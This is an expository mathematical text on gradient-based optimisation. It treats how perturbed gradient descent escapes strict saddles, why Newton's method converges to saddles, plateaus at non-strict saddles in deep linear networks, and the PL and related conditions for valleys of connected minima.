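Between any two points, the Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance between them. On Nesterov's function with |y| ≤ 1, ρ is 6. With δ = 0.001, the Hessian must have no eigenvalue below about −0.077. This rules out the saddle, where the lowest eigenvalue is −1, and leaves only points close to the minima.

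Let Δ be the gap between f at the start and its greatest lower bound, let d be the number of variables, and let p be the permitted probability of failure. For δ up to L²/ρ, Jin and colleagues proved that the number of iterations is at most a constant times

(LΔ/δ²) · log⁴(dLΔ/(δ²p))

Apart from the logarithmic factor, this is the standard bound for plain gradient descent to find any point with gradient norm at most δ. The guarantee holds from every starting point, including one exactly on a saddle.

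The two bounds agree because f falls at a similar average rate whether the gradient is large or the iterates are escaping from a saddle. A step of size 1/L lowers f by at least δ²/(2L) if the gradient norm is at least δ. Where the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −√(ρδ), the displacement grows by a factor of about 1 + √(ρδ)/L per step, so an escape takes about L/√(ρδ) steps, up to logarithms. The escape lowers f by about √(δ³/ρ), an average of about δ²/L per step. Since f can fall by at most Δ in total, the method can take only about LΔ/δ² steps in either case.

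The method fails at a saddle only if the random point lands in a thin region from which the iterates do not escape in time. On x² − y² with η = ¼, |y| is still below 1 after 30 steps only if the starting point is within about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the line y = 0. A random point in a disc of radius 0.01 around the saddle has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being that close.

On a general function the region is curved and its shape is unknown, but Jin and colleagues show that it must be thin. Take two points in the ball that differ only along the direction of most negative curvature. The distance between their runs grows exponentially. The 2019 paper simplifies the rest of the argument with the bound

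‖x_t − x₀‖ ≤ √(2ηt(f(x₀) − f(x_t)))

for t steps of gradient descent with η at most 1/L. If neither run lowered f by much, both would stay near where they started, which is impossible once they are far apart. At least one of them therefore escapes. Any line in the escape direction meets the stuck region only in a very short interval, so the region fills only a small fraction of the ball.

The number of variables has little effect on how many steps it takes to escape a saddle point. A random displacement of length r in d dimensions typically has a component of about r/√d in any given direction, which is a thousandth of r when there are a million variables. If the component along the direction of negative curvature grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, it takes only about 17 extra steps to make up the difference.

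Earlier analyses of noisy gradient methods gave much larger bounds. In the table, d is the number of variables, and the last three rows omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Information used | Iterations, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at every step, 2015 analysis | gradients | polynomial in d/δ, of degree at least 4 |
| Normalised gradient steps with noise, 2016 | gradients | d³ times a polynomial in 1/δ |
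| Perturbed gradient descent, 2017 | gradients | log⁴(d)/δ² |
| Noise at every step, 2019 analysis | gradients | 1/δ² |
| Perturbed accelerated gradient descent, 2017 | gradients | 1/δ^1.75 |
| Cubic regularisation, 2006 | gradients and Hessians | 1/δ^1.5 |

For δ = 0.001, the last three entries are 1,000,000, about 178,000 and about 32,000. The 2019 analysis by Jin and colleagues allows a simpler algorithm that adds a small normally distributed perturbation at every step, without checking the gradient's size. Noise from sampled data can have a similar effect if it is strong enough in every direction.

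All these bounds assume that the gradient and the Hessian are Lipschitz continuous, which is not true on the whole plane even for Nesterov's function. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the first such guarantees for gradient-based methods under weaker smoothness conditions.

Du and colleagues proved that perturbed gradient descent passes their chain of d saddles in a number of iterations polynomial in d, with probability at least 1 − e^(−d). They also compared it numerically with plain gradient descent on the chains with 5 and 10 variables. Both methods used a step size of 1/(4b), and the perturbation had a radius of e/100, or about 0.027. Plain gradient descent spent longer at each successive saddle, by a roughly constant factor that increased with b/a. The perturbed version took about the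 same number of steps at every saddle and was faster in all the runs.

In the numerical example above, with ten variables and a perturbation radius of 0.01, the typical displacement in the escape direction is about 0.003, which grows to 1 in 15 steps. Passing ten saddles then takes a few hundred steps, including the approach to each one, instead of 75,000.

### Saddles that attract Newton's method

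Knowing the curvature does not by itself help an optimiser avoid saddles. Newton's method approximates f near the current point by a quadratic function and jumps to the stationary point of that function:

x ← x − (∇²f(x))⁻¹∇f(x)

Newton's method divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. Near a stationary point, that component is about λ times the displacement from the point along the eigenvector, so the step approximately cancels the displacement whether λ is positive or negative. On x² − y², Newton's method reaches the saddle in one step from any starting point.

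On Nesterov's function, one step sets x to zero and replaces y by

2y³/(3y² − 1)

From y = 0.3 this gives −0.074, then 0.0008, then about −10⁻⁹. Newton's method converges to the saddle from every start with |y| below 1/√5 (about 0.447). If the starting y is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, it ends at the saddle about 45% of the time, whereas the probability for gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is zero. When |y| starts above 1/√3 (about 0.577), Newton's method converges to the minimum on the same side. Between these two thresholds, the outcome varies erratically with the starting point. For example, a start at y = 0.5 reaches the minimum at −1 in one step.

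The proof that gradient descent avoids saddles does not carry over to Newton's method, because it needs a direction in which small displacements from the saddle grow. Near a stationary point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, Newton's method shrinks small displacements in every direction, so it converges even to a maximum if it starts close enough. Convergence stability does not cover the method either, since a run can end at a higher value of f than it started with. The first step from (0, 0.3) raises f from about −0.043 to −0.003.

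Several modifications of Newton's method, including trust-region methods, use the Hessian without this defect. The saddle-free Newton method divides the gradient component along each eigenvector by the absolute value of the eigenvalue, so it moves downhill along directions of negative curvature. On Nesterov's function, its first step takes y from 0.3 to 0.67, and it then converges to the minimum at y = 1. Cubic regularisation minimises the quadratic approximation plus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step length.

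Lee and colleagues noted in 2016 that the computation per iteration in methods that use the full Hessian typically grows with the square or cube of the number of variables, d, while the computation in a gradient step grows in proportion to d. With a million variables, the Hessian has 10¹² entries. Some methods reduce the computation by using only products of the Hessian with chosen vectors, and for many functions each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. These methods need on the order of log(d)/δ^1.75 products to meet the same two conditions as perturbed gradient descent.

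## Saddle and inflection points without negative curvature

The avoidance theorems for gradient descent apply only to saddles whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, because their proofs rely on a direction in which each step multiplies small displacements by a factor above 1. If the lowest eigenvalue is zero, the largest factor is exactly 1, and higher derivatives determine whether the iterates approach the point or leave it. They may leave very slowly, and from a large share of starting points they may never leave.

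### An inflection point that traps the iterates

On f(x) = x³ with η = 0.1, gradient descent replaces x by x − 0.3x². From any start between 0 and 10/3, the iterates stay positive and decrease to 0. Each step increases 1/x by 0.3/(1 − 0.3x), which is close to 0.3 once x is small, so x is about 1/(0.3k) after k steps. Starting from x = 1, it is about 0.0033 after 1,000 steps.

Iterates escape from every negative starting point, but the escape is slow too. From −10⁻⁶, they take about 3.3 million steps to reach −1, compared with 76 for an equal displacement from the saddle of x² − y².

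The starting points that lead to the origin of x³ fill an interval, even though the origin is not a minimum. Muşat and Boumal use this example to show that their theorem on backtracking cannot extend to saddles without negative curvature. The usual proof fails because the centre-stable manifold theorem confines the trapped iterates only in directions where the factor exceeds 1. The origin of x³ has no such direction, so the set W of trapped points can have positive volume.

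With more variables, the share of nearby starts that get trapped depends on the function. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives the sum of the cubes of n variables as an example of a saddle without negative curvature. Gradient descent treats each variable separately, so it converges to the origin only if no variable starts below zero. That is true of one in 2ⁿ nearby starts, or about one in a thousand for ten variables. If all but one of the cubes become squares, half the nearby starts converge to the origin for any n.

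The origin of f(x) = x³ is not convergence-stable, since f is lower just to its left. But gradient descent that stops when the slope is at most δ = 0.001 can stop on either side of the origin, because the slope 3x² is within that limit whenever |x| is below about 0.018. Starting from x = 1, it stops after about 175 steps, and starting from x = −0.01, it stops immediately.

Checking the curvature as well as the gradient barely helps. With δ = 0.001, every point between about −0.013 and 0.018 meets both conditions that perturbed gradient descent is designed to satisfy. The polynomial that disproves the printed corollary on convergence stability has a similar problem near its inflection point at 0.3.

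### A three-layer network with one weight per layer

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear units in between. In the simplest three-layer case each matrix is a single number, so the network turns an input x into w₁w₂w₃x. If it has to learn to return its input unchanged, a suitable error function is

f = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)²

The minima are the points where the product is 1. At every other stationary point at least two weights are zero, so these points make up the three coordinate axes. At (0, 0, c) the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, so every point on the axes except the origin is a strict saddle. The negative curvature weakens as c approaches 0, and at the origin the gradient and the whole Hessian are zero. Near the origin, f is approximately ½ − w₁w₂w₃, so it is below its value of ½ at the origin when the product is positive and above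 it when the product is negative.

Write p for the product w₁w₂w₃. Gradient flow changes w₁ at the rate (1 − p)w₂w₃, and the other two weights follow the same pattern. If all three weights equal w, then

dw/dt = (1 − w³)w²

While w is small, 1/w falls by about 1 per unit of time, so the flow takes about 100 units to leave the region near w = 0 if it starts from w = 0.01. With two layers, the rate is (1 − w²)w, so w grows exponentially at first and leaving takes about 5 units from the same start. Starting from 0.001 raises these times to about 1,000 and 7. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about ten steps per unit of time.

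The error f stays almost constant for most of the time before it drops. By time 90 the three weights have grown to about 0.1, but f has fallen only from 0.499999 to 0.499. The gradient norm stays below 0.001 until about time 58, so an optimiser with a gradient tolerance of δ = 0.001 would stop at the start.

Almost every start nevertheless leads to a minimum. Under gradient flow, the square of each weight changes at the same rate:

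d(w₁²)/dt = d(w₂²)/dt = d(w₃²)/dt = 2p(1 − p)

The differences between the squared weights therefore never change. These differences are all zero at the origin, so a path can converge there only if the three weights start with the same absolute value. The starting points that satisfy this lie on four lines, which have no volume. A path that converges to (0, 0, c) must start with w₁² = w₂², which holds only on two planes. If the absolute values of the three weights are all different at the start, the flow cannot converge to any saddle.

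The path also cannot diverge to infinity. When p is negative or above 1, all three squares shrink. When p is between 0 and 1, p rises towards 1 without passing it, and the squares all grow by the same amount. That amount must stay below 1, because otherwise the product of the squares would exceed 1. So the path is bounded, and since f is analytic, it converges to a single point, which must be a minimum.

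Gradient descent only approximately preserves the differences between squared weights. One step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²(1 − p)²w₃². If w₃ is the smallest weight in absolute value, these factors approach 1 so quickly along any path into the origin that a nonzero difference cannot shrink to zero. With small steps, gradient descent therefore converges to the origin from almost no starting point, and the avoidance theorems cover the other points on the axes.

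The table gives the time that gradient flow takes to bring the product to 0.7.

| Starting weights | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 1 | about 5 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.1 | about 30 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | about 100 |
| −0.010, 0.011, 0.012 | about 470 |
| −0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | never |

The first two starts lie near strict saddles. At the one closer to the origin, the negative curvature is weaker and the flow takes longer to leave. In the fourth row the product is negative, so all the weights shrink at first. When the smallest reaches zero, the others are about 0.0046 and 0.0066. The smallest weight then changes sign, which makes the product positive, and the weights grow again. In the last row the weights are equal in size, so all three shrink together and the flow converges to the origin.

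### Capture and delay

The origin of x³ captures half the nearby starts, while the origin of the three-layer network only delays nearly all of them. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, give a condition under which a saddle can only delay. They describe a position near the saddle by its distance r and its direction u. Let P be the lowest-order part of the Taylor expansion after the constant, let k be its degree, and let p(u) now stand for the value of P at distance 1 in direction u. Close to the saddle, gradient flow approximately satisfies

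dr/dt = −k rᵏ⁻¹ p(u)

The distance to the saddle shrinks while p(u) is positive and grows while it is negative, and the direction u moves downhill on p. A path can therefore converge to the saddle only if its direction settles where p is zero or positive. The condition requires p to curve downwards in some direction at every stationary point where p is zero or positive, so that only exceptional paths can settle there. If the stationary points of p are also isolated, the set of starting points from which gradient flow converges to the saddle has zero volume.

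The three-layer network, where P is −w₁w₂w₃, meets both conditions. Its p is positive at four stationary points, all maxima, and zero at six more, which lie along the axes and are saddles of p. The monkey saddle x³ − 3xy², which has three downward slopes, also meets them, because its p is positive at three maxima and negative at all other stationary points.

The condition fails for x³ because the only directions are left and right, p is 1 on the right, and the direction cannot change gradually from right to left. It also fails for x³ + y³, where the direction halfway between the positive axes is a local minimum of p, with a value of about 0.71. Every starting point with x and y both positive converges to the origin.

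These results concern gradient flow, and the authors conjecture that they also hold when the stationary points of p are not isolated. This matters for networks with full weight matrices, where rotating the hidden layers leaves the error unchanged, which produces continuous families of stationary points. The paper proves that the origin of a deep linear network satisfies the curvature condition whenever the inputs and targets are correlated, but it does not prove that the stationary points are isolated.

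### Plateaus in deep linear networks

Under mild conditions on the data, every stationary point of a linear network with squared error is a global minimum or a saddle. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz determined which saddles have negative curvature. All of them do in networks with two layers, but some do not in deeper networks. At those exceptions, the product of the weight matrices is the best possible fit of some rank r (the number of independent directions in its output), where r is below the highest rank the network can represent. A stationary point with such a product is a saddle without negative curvature if at least three of the weight matrices also have rank r.

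Suppose a three-layer network with two inputs and two outputs has to multiply the first input by 3 and leave the second unchanged. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and all three weight matrices start as 0.01 times the identity. The matrices stay diagonal under gradient flow, so the problem splits into two scalar networks. Learning a coefficient s takes about 100/s units of time, so the network learns the 3 at about time 33 and the 1 at about time 100. The error, half the sum of squared differences from the target matrix, starts at 5, drops to 0.5 and later to almost zero. Between the drops, the network computes the best rank-one fit and stays near a saddle without negative curvature.

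An optimiser that stops on this plateau returns a model too simple to capture all the detail in the data. This can be useful if the missing detail is noise, and researchers study it as a form of implicit regularisation, a preference for simple solutions that comes from the training method. Stopping there can also be a mistake that the gradient and Hessian don't reveal, because at such a saddle they look like those at a degenerate minimum.

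Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz also tested the delay on five-layer linear networks with random data. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and started it at a distance from each saddle of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam quickly left the strict saddles but usually needed many more passes through the data to leave the non-strict ones.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same pattern, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in networks that start with small weights. The error alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops as the network learns more complex functions. Researchers have proved this for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data, but no proof yet covers all of training for deeper networks.

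Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated the length of the first plateau for networks with smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent. If r layers at the input end start with weights of size ε and the others start at ordinary size, the time to leave grows in proportion to

- log(1/ε) for r = 2;
- 1/εʳ⁻² for r of 3 or more.

The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality. In the scalar network, the wait was 5 units with two small weights and 100 with three. For four small layers and ε = 0.01, the corresponding formula gives about 5,000 units.

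The proof adapts the conserved-differences argument. In a linear network, gradient flow conserves the difference between the sums of squared weights in adjacent layers. With a nonlinear activation σ, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a unit's input. For the hyperbolic tangent, this expression is about −2z³/3 when z is small, so the drift is negligible. Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula numerically for r from 1 to 6. They fitted one constant for each r at the smallest ε, and the formula then closely predicted the times for the other values of ε.

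The time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and target, and the theory does not apply if this correlation is zero. For networks with a single output, the paper finds that all features of the target begin to emerge together. The two drops in the linear example above came from two separate outputs.

Training on random samples of the data does not remove the plateaus. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that sampling noise does not fundamentally alter the movement from saddle to saddle. In the scalar network, the gradient for each example contains a product of two weights, so the noise shrinks along with the gradient near the origin.

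For networks with full weight matrices, existing theorems leave open whether some saddles capture training runs. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) proves that gradient flow converges from almost every start to a stationary point without negative curvature. With two layers, such a point must be a global minimum. With three or more, the limit may be a saddle, as *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes for gradient descent.

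### What higher derivatives can decide

At a local minimum, the third derivative must be zero along every direction in which the curvature is zero. Otherwise f would fall along that direction or its opposite. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, showed how to check this condition in polynomial time. Their algorithm alternates cubic regularisation with steps based on third derivatives, and converges to points that satisfy the condition.

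The test rules out the origin of x³ and that of the three-layer network, where f falls along the direction (1, 1, 1), but not the origin of x⁵ or of a four-layer scalar network, where the first three derivatives are all zero.

A function can also have a saddle that can't be detected along straight lines. *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) gives the example y² − x²y. Along every line through the origin the function at first rises or stays constant, but on the parabola y = x²/2 it equals −x⁴/4. Gradient flow from a nearby start first moves close to the parabola and then follows it outwards, with x growing at a rate of about x³. From x = 0.01 this takes about 5,000 units of time. Only starts with x = 0 lead to the origin, so the saddle slows gradient flow from other nearby starts but doesn't trap it, even though the saddle fails the condition of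 Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg.

For cubic polynomials, Ahmadi and Zhang showed that a stationary point with no negative curvature is a local minimum if and only if the gradient of the cubic terms is zero along every direction of zero curvature. In the example, the cubic term is −x²y, and its gradient at the zero-curvature direction (1, 0) is (0, −1), so the origin is not a local minimum. This test also takes polynomial time.

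Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether a stationary point of a polynomial is a local minimum is NP-hard from degree four onwards. This means that no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP. Take a symmetric matrix M and let f be the sum of Mᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ² over all i and j. At the origin, all derivatives up to the third are zero. Multiplying x by t multiplies f by t⁴, so the origin is a local minimum exactly when f is never negative. Since the squares xᵢ² can take any non-negative values, this holds exactly when yᵀMy is non-negative for every vector y with no negative entries. Checking this condition is a known NP-hard problem. Small cases are easy. For example, x⁴ − 2cx²y² + y⁴ has a minimum at the origin if and only if c is at most 1.

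Recognising a strict local minimum is also NP-hard. For polynomials, the strict local minima are the isolated ones, so by the theorem of Deng and colleagues, deciding whether a given point is convergence-stable is NP-hard too. *On types of degenerate critical points of real polynomial functions* (Guo and Phạm, 2017) gives a method for classifying isolated stationary points of polynomials, but it requires solving optimisation problems, some of which are NP-hard.

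A suitable point can be hard to find even when it is easy to recognise. Anandkumar and Ge proved that finding a point that passes the corresponding fourth-order test is NP-hard. Ahmadi and Zhang reduced the search for a local minimum of a cubic polynomial to semidefinite programs, a tractable kind of convex problem, but deciding whether a cubic has any stationary point is NP-hard.

Finding even an approximate stationary point can be hard. Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a point with a small enough gradient on cubic polynomials in n variables, even when the allowed gradient norm grows almost as fast as √n and an exact stationary point with entries −1, 0 and 1 exists. This is compatible with the guarantee for gradient descent, which requires f to be L-smooth and bounded below,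 because a polynomial of degree exactly three is neither on the whole space.

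## A valley of connected minima

The function |x + 1| + |x − 1| has a minimum at every point between −1 and 1. The slope is 2 or −2 outside this interval and zero inside it, so gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches inside. From x = 2.5, a step size of 0.1 moves it 0.2 to the left at each step until it stops at 0.9. With a step size of 0.3, it stops at 0.7. If we then move it to 0.6, it stays there.

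These minima are not parametric-stable either. Deng and colleagues tilt the flat part of the function by subtracting λx, where λ is small. The only minimum is then at 1 if λ is positive, however small, and at −1 if λ is negative. They also show how to build such a function for any smooth curve of minima with two ends, so that the slightest tilt leaves a stationary point only at one end.

### The valley xy = 1

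In two dimensions, the connected minima can form a curve, as they do for

f(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

This is the error of a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, trained to return its input unchanged. The minima are the points where xy = 1. They form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The only other stationary point is the origin, a strict saddle.

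As in the three-layer network, gradient flow changes x² and y² at the same rate, so x² − y² stays constant. From (1.1, 1), where this difference is 0.21, the flow ends at about (1.054, 0.949), the minimum on the same branch with that difference. This endpoint is 0.074 from (1, 1). Gradient descent multiplies the difference by 1 − η²(1 − xy)² at each step. With η = 0.1, it ends within 0.0001 of the flow's endpoint.

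Gradient flow reaches (1, 1) only from points with x = y > 0. This half-line has no area, so gradient flow avoids (1, 1) from almost every start, just as it avoids a saddle. The same is true of every other single point in the valley. But gradient flow that starts near a saddle almost always moves away from it, while flow that starts within 0.1 of (1, 1) always ends at a minimum at most about 0.1 from it.

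Each minimum in the valley is Lyapunov stable under gradient flow, because f is analytic. None is convergence-stable, because none is isolated.

### Why large networks have such valleys

Suppose a network has m weights and must produce n given numbers on its training data. Its error is zero when the weights solve n equations in m unknowns. If m is larger than n and the equations are independent, the solutions form a surface of dimension m − n. The valley above has two weights and one equation, so its solutions form a curve. For a network with 10,000 weights, one output and 1,000 training examples, the solutions would form a 9,000-dimensional surface.

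The equations are not always independent. For example, w₁² + w₂² = 0 is one equation in two unknowns but has only one solution. A theorem by Cooper rules out such cases for smooth networks trained with squared error. As Deng and colleagues report it, after a slight perturbation of the training inputs, any zero-error points of an overparameterised network form a smooth, high-dimensional surface.

Connected minima can also come from redundant parameters. For example, doubling x and halving y leaves the product xy unchanged. Rebjock and Boumal describe the same effect for a matrix written as a product of two factors, where inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors doesn't change the product.

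Deng and colleagues conclude from Cooper's theorem that no zero-error point of a smooth overparameterised network is convergence-stable when the network is trained on squared error without regularisation. They define overparameterised as having more weights than data points. This is the right count for a network with one output, but in general each example gives one equation per output. For instance, a network that maps x to (w₁x, w₂x) has two weights, and a single example with x = 1 and target (1, 2) fixes both.

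They use the stratification behind the convergence lemma to extend the conclusion to non-isolated minima of networks with kinks. Near such a minimum, every stationary point is also a non-isolated minimum. The stratification also implies that the error takes only finitely many values across the stationary points in a bounded region of weights.

### A defect of the optimiser or of the criterion

Based on this result, Deng and colleagues warn that even if training starts very close to a global minimum, slightly different starting points "could result in qualitatively different trained parameters". They also note that solutions with the same training error can have very different accuracy on new data.

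Minima in the same valley can give different predictions. Suppose the model a + bt is fitted to a single data point, with value 1 at t = 1. Its minima form the line a + b = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error leaves a − b unchanged, so the starting point determines which minimum it reaches. Starting from (a, b) = (0, 0), it ends at (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 1.5 at t = 2. Starting from (1, −1), it ends at (1.5, −0.5), which predicts 0.5 there. In the valley xy = 1, by contrast, all the minima represent the same model.

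These two starts are far apart, however. Nearby starts would lead to nearby minima and similar predictions. Because convergence stability fails, gradient descent need not return to the same minimum, but the difference may be small.

Convergence stability covers many other methods, some of which can travel far. A method that starts at (1.1, 1) could move along the valley floor in small steps and stop at (10, 0.1). It would meet all three conditions of the definition, since f stays close to zero along the path.

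f has the same value at (1, 1) as at the neighbouring minima, so it would be odd to call this behaviour a defect of the optimiser. To single out one point, we have to change the function. Adding (ε/2)(x² + y²), a common form of regularisation, leaves two minima for small ε, at x = y = √(1 − ε) and x = y = −√(1 − ε). Both are isolated and therefore convergence-stable.

But the regularised function can behave much like the original in practice. With ε = 0.001, the curvature along the valley at each minimum is about 0.002, so gradient descent with step size 0.1 needs about 3,500 steps to halve a displacement in that direction. An optimiser with δ = 0.001 may stop near (1.44, 0.69), more than half a unit from the minimum.

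Convergence stability is therefore the right test of whether an optimiser of unlimited precision would return to the same parameters. Training can stay close to a good solution without meeting this criterion, so showing that it stays close requires results that treat the valley as a whole.

### Four descriptions of a well-shaped valley

Let z be a local minimum of f with value f\*, let S be the set of all local minima with that value, and let dist(x, S) be the distance from x to the nearest point in S. The table lists four conditions on f near z, each with a constant μ > 0.

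| Condition | Requirement near z | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) | ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f\*) | points well above the floor have a steep slope |
| Error bound | ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ dist(x, S) | points far from the floor have a steep slope |
| Quadratic growth | f(x) − f\* ≥ (μ/2) dist(x, S)² | the walls rise at least as fast as a parabola |
| Morse–Bott | S is a smooth curve or surface, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction perpendicular to it | the floor is smooth and the walls curve upwards |

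For f(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)², the squared gradient norm is 2(x² + y²)f, so the PL condition holds with constant μ wherever x² + y² is at least μ. At the minimum (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 across the valley and 0 along it. By contrast, x⁴ is too flat near its minimum to satisfy any of the four conditions, though it does meet Morse–Bott's requirement that the floor be smooth.

Rebjock and Boumal proved that the four conditions are equivalent near a local minimum if f is C², meaning its second derivatives are continuous. Passing from one condition to another may require a slightly smaller μ and a smaller neighbourhood.

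Three of the steps follow from a Taylor expansion. Let v be the displacement from the nearest minimum to x, and H the Hessian at that minimum. Near the valley, f(x) − f\* is approximately ½vᵀHv and the gradient is approximately Hv.

- Morse–Bott implies quadratic growth, because v is perpendicular to the valley, so vᵀHv is at least μ‖v‖².
- Quadratic growth implies the error bound, because it makes vᵀHv at least μ‖v‖², and so Hv has length at least μ‖v‖.
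- The error bound implies PL, because ½vᵀHv is at most ½‖v‖‖Hv‖, and the error bound limits ‖v‖ to ‖∇f‖/μ.

The remaining step, from PL to Morse–Bott, is harder because the definition of PL does not involve the shape of S. If we move a short distance t from a minimum along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ > 0, the function rises by about λt²/2 and the gradient norm is about λt, so PL requires λ ≥ μ. Every eigenvalue at a minimum near z is therefore either zero or at least μ. The Hessian eigenvalues of a C² function change continuously, so none can jump from zero to μ along S, and the number d of positive eigenvalues stays the same.

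The gradient has d components along the eigenvectors at z with positive eigenvalues. The points near z where these components vanish form a smooth surface. Rebjock and Boumal show that near z the rest of the gradient is negligible by comparison, so the whole gradient vanishes on this surface. By PL, all its points are minima.

This rules out a valley that crosses itself. The minima of x²y² are the two axes, and the Hessian is zero where they meet, so PL fails there. The function x²y²/(x² + y²), set to zero at the origin, has the same minima and satisfies PL, but it is not C² at the crossing. Quadratic growth also does not imply PL without continuous second derivatives. For example, 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|) is at least x² everywhere, but it has other local minima arbitrarily close to the origin, so PL fails there.

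### Approaching the valley and settling in it

Rebjock and Boumal's version of the capture theorem covers a compact (closed and bounded) set of minima with no other stationary points nearby. If the method satisfies the same assumptions as for an isolated minimum, then once an iterate comes close enough to the set, all later iterates stay nearby and their distance to the set tends to zero.

This theorem applies to a ring of minima, such as the unit circle for (x² + y² − 1)². It does not imply that the iterates converge to one point of the ring, and on other functions they can circle for ever, as in Curry's example. The theorem also does not apply to the valley xy = 1, which extends to infinity.

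For convergence to a single point, it is enough to bound the length of the path. The Łojasiewicz argument does this under PL, which is the case α = 1/2. Gradient flow that starts near the valley travels at most

√(2(f(x₀) − f\*)/μ)

From (1.1, 1), with μ = 2, the bound is about 0.071, and the flow travels about 0.069. For gradient descent with step size 1/L, the bound is twice as large. Rebjock and Boumal show that a minimum is Lyapunov stable if the path length tends to zero as the start approaches the minimum and the steps near it also shrink to zero. Under PL, the iterates from each nearby start then converge to a single minimum close by, even if the valley is unbounded.

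The bound also limits how much a small change in the starting point matters. At distance r from a minimum, f exceeds f\* by at most Lr²/2, so gradient descent with step size 1/L travels at most 2r√(L/μ). If L/μ is 4, it ends within 5r of that minimum. If L/μ is 10,000, it is only guaranteed to end within 201r, so when μ is very small the bound does not rule out the large differences that Deng and colleagues warn about.

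PL also determines the speed. With step size 1/L, each step lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), and PL makes this at least μ/L times the remaining gap. Therefore

f(xₖ₊₁) − f\* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(xₖ) − f\*)

The gap shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, which is called linear convergence. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the minimum need not be unique. Textbooks often instead assume strong convexity, meaning f curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) shows that strong convexity implies PL with the same constant.

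On ½(xy − 1)² with η = 0.1, the error xy − 1 shrinks by about a fifth per step near (1.054, 0.949), so it falls from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 20 steps. The iterates approach their limit at the same rate. Convergence to one particular solution is a stronger conclusion than convergence of the error alone, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) trace it to Boris Polyak's original 1963 work in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*.

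Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2023) proved in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* that gradient descent with a fixed step converges linearly to the optimal value on a class of smooth functions if and only if those functions satisfy PL. But a linear rate can still be slow. Karimi and colleagues report Francis Bach's objection that μ may be so small that the usual guarantee for convex functions is better for any reasonable number of steps.

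### Methods that leave the valley

A method can lower f at every step and still fail to approach the minima. Rebjock and Boumal give the example

f(x, y) = eˣy²

The minima of f fill the x-axis, and there are no other stationary points. Consider the rule that replaces (x, y) with (x − y², y). Each step multiplies f by e^(−y²), so f falls at every step off the axis. The steps are short near the axis, but y never changes. Starting from (0, 0.1), the method reaches (−10, 0.1) after 1,000 steps. The function value has dropped from 0.01 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the distance to the nearest minimum is still 0.1.

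The function values fall because the valley gets flatter to the left, where μ is about 2eˣ. Set capture does not apply because the x-axis is unbounded. The path-length argument does not apply either, because the steps are almost perpendicular to the gradient and lower f very little for their length. Gradient flow from the same start keeps x − y²/4 constant, so it ends on the axis at x = −0.0025.

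Methods that use the Hessian can also fail because the Hessian can be nearly singular close to the valley. On ½(x² + 1)y², where the minima again fill the x-axis, one step of Newton's method from such a point, about (0.5773, 0.01), lands roughly 67 units from the axis. Cubic regularisation avoids this, and Rebjock and Boumal prove that near a PL valley its iterates approach the minima quadratically, meaning that each new distance is at most a constant times the square of the last.

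Trust-region methods also limit the step, but they can choose poor steps near a curved valley. The minima of a convex function form a convex set, so f cannot be convex near a curved valley and must have negative curvature at points arbitrarily close to the minima. At (1.1, 1), for example, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian of ½(xy − 1)² is about −0.10. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic model's lowest point in the trust region is on the edge, so the exact solution is a step of the full permitted length, however close the iterate is to the valley.

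Rebjock and Boumal show this on f(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)². At (0, 0.99), with a trust region of radius 1, the exact solution is a step of almost 1 to the left or right and about 0.01 upwards. The step lands near (−1, 1) or (1, 1), where f is about 1, so the method rejects it and reduces the radius. But one could change f near those points so that the method accepts the step and leaves the ring.

The change would normally have to make f lower at the landing point than on the ring. The model predicts a drop of about 0.04, but f at (0, 0.99) is only 0.0004 above its value of zero on the ring. If the method requires at least a tenth of the predicted drop, it can accept the step only if f is negative at the landing point. The example therefore shows that the method can leave a ring of local minima, but not that it would leave a ring of global minima in this way.

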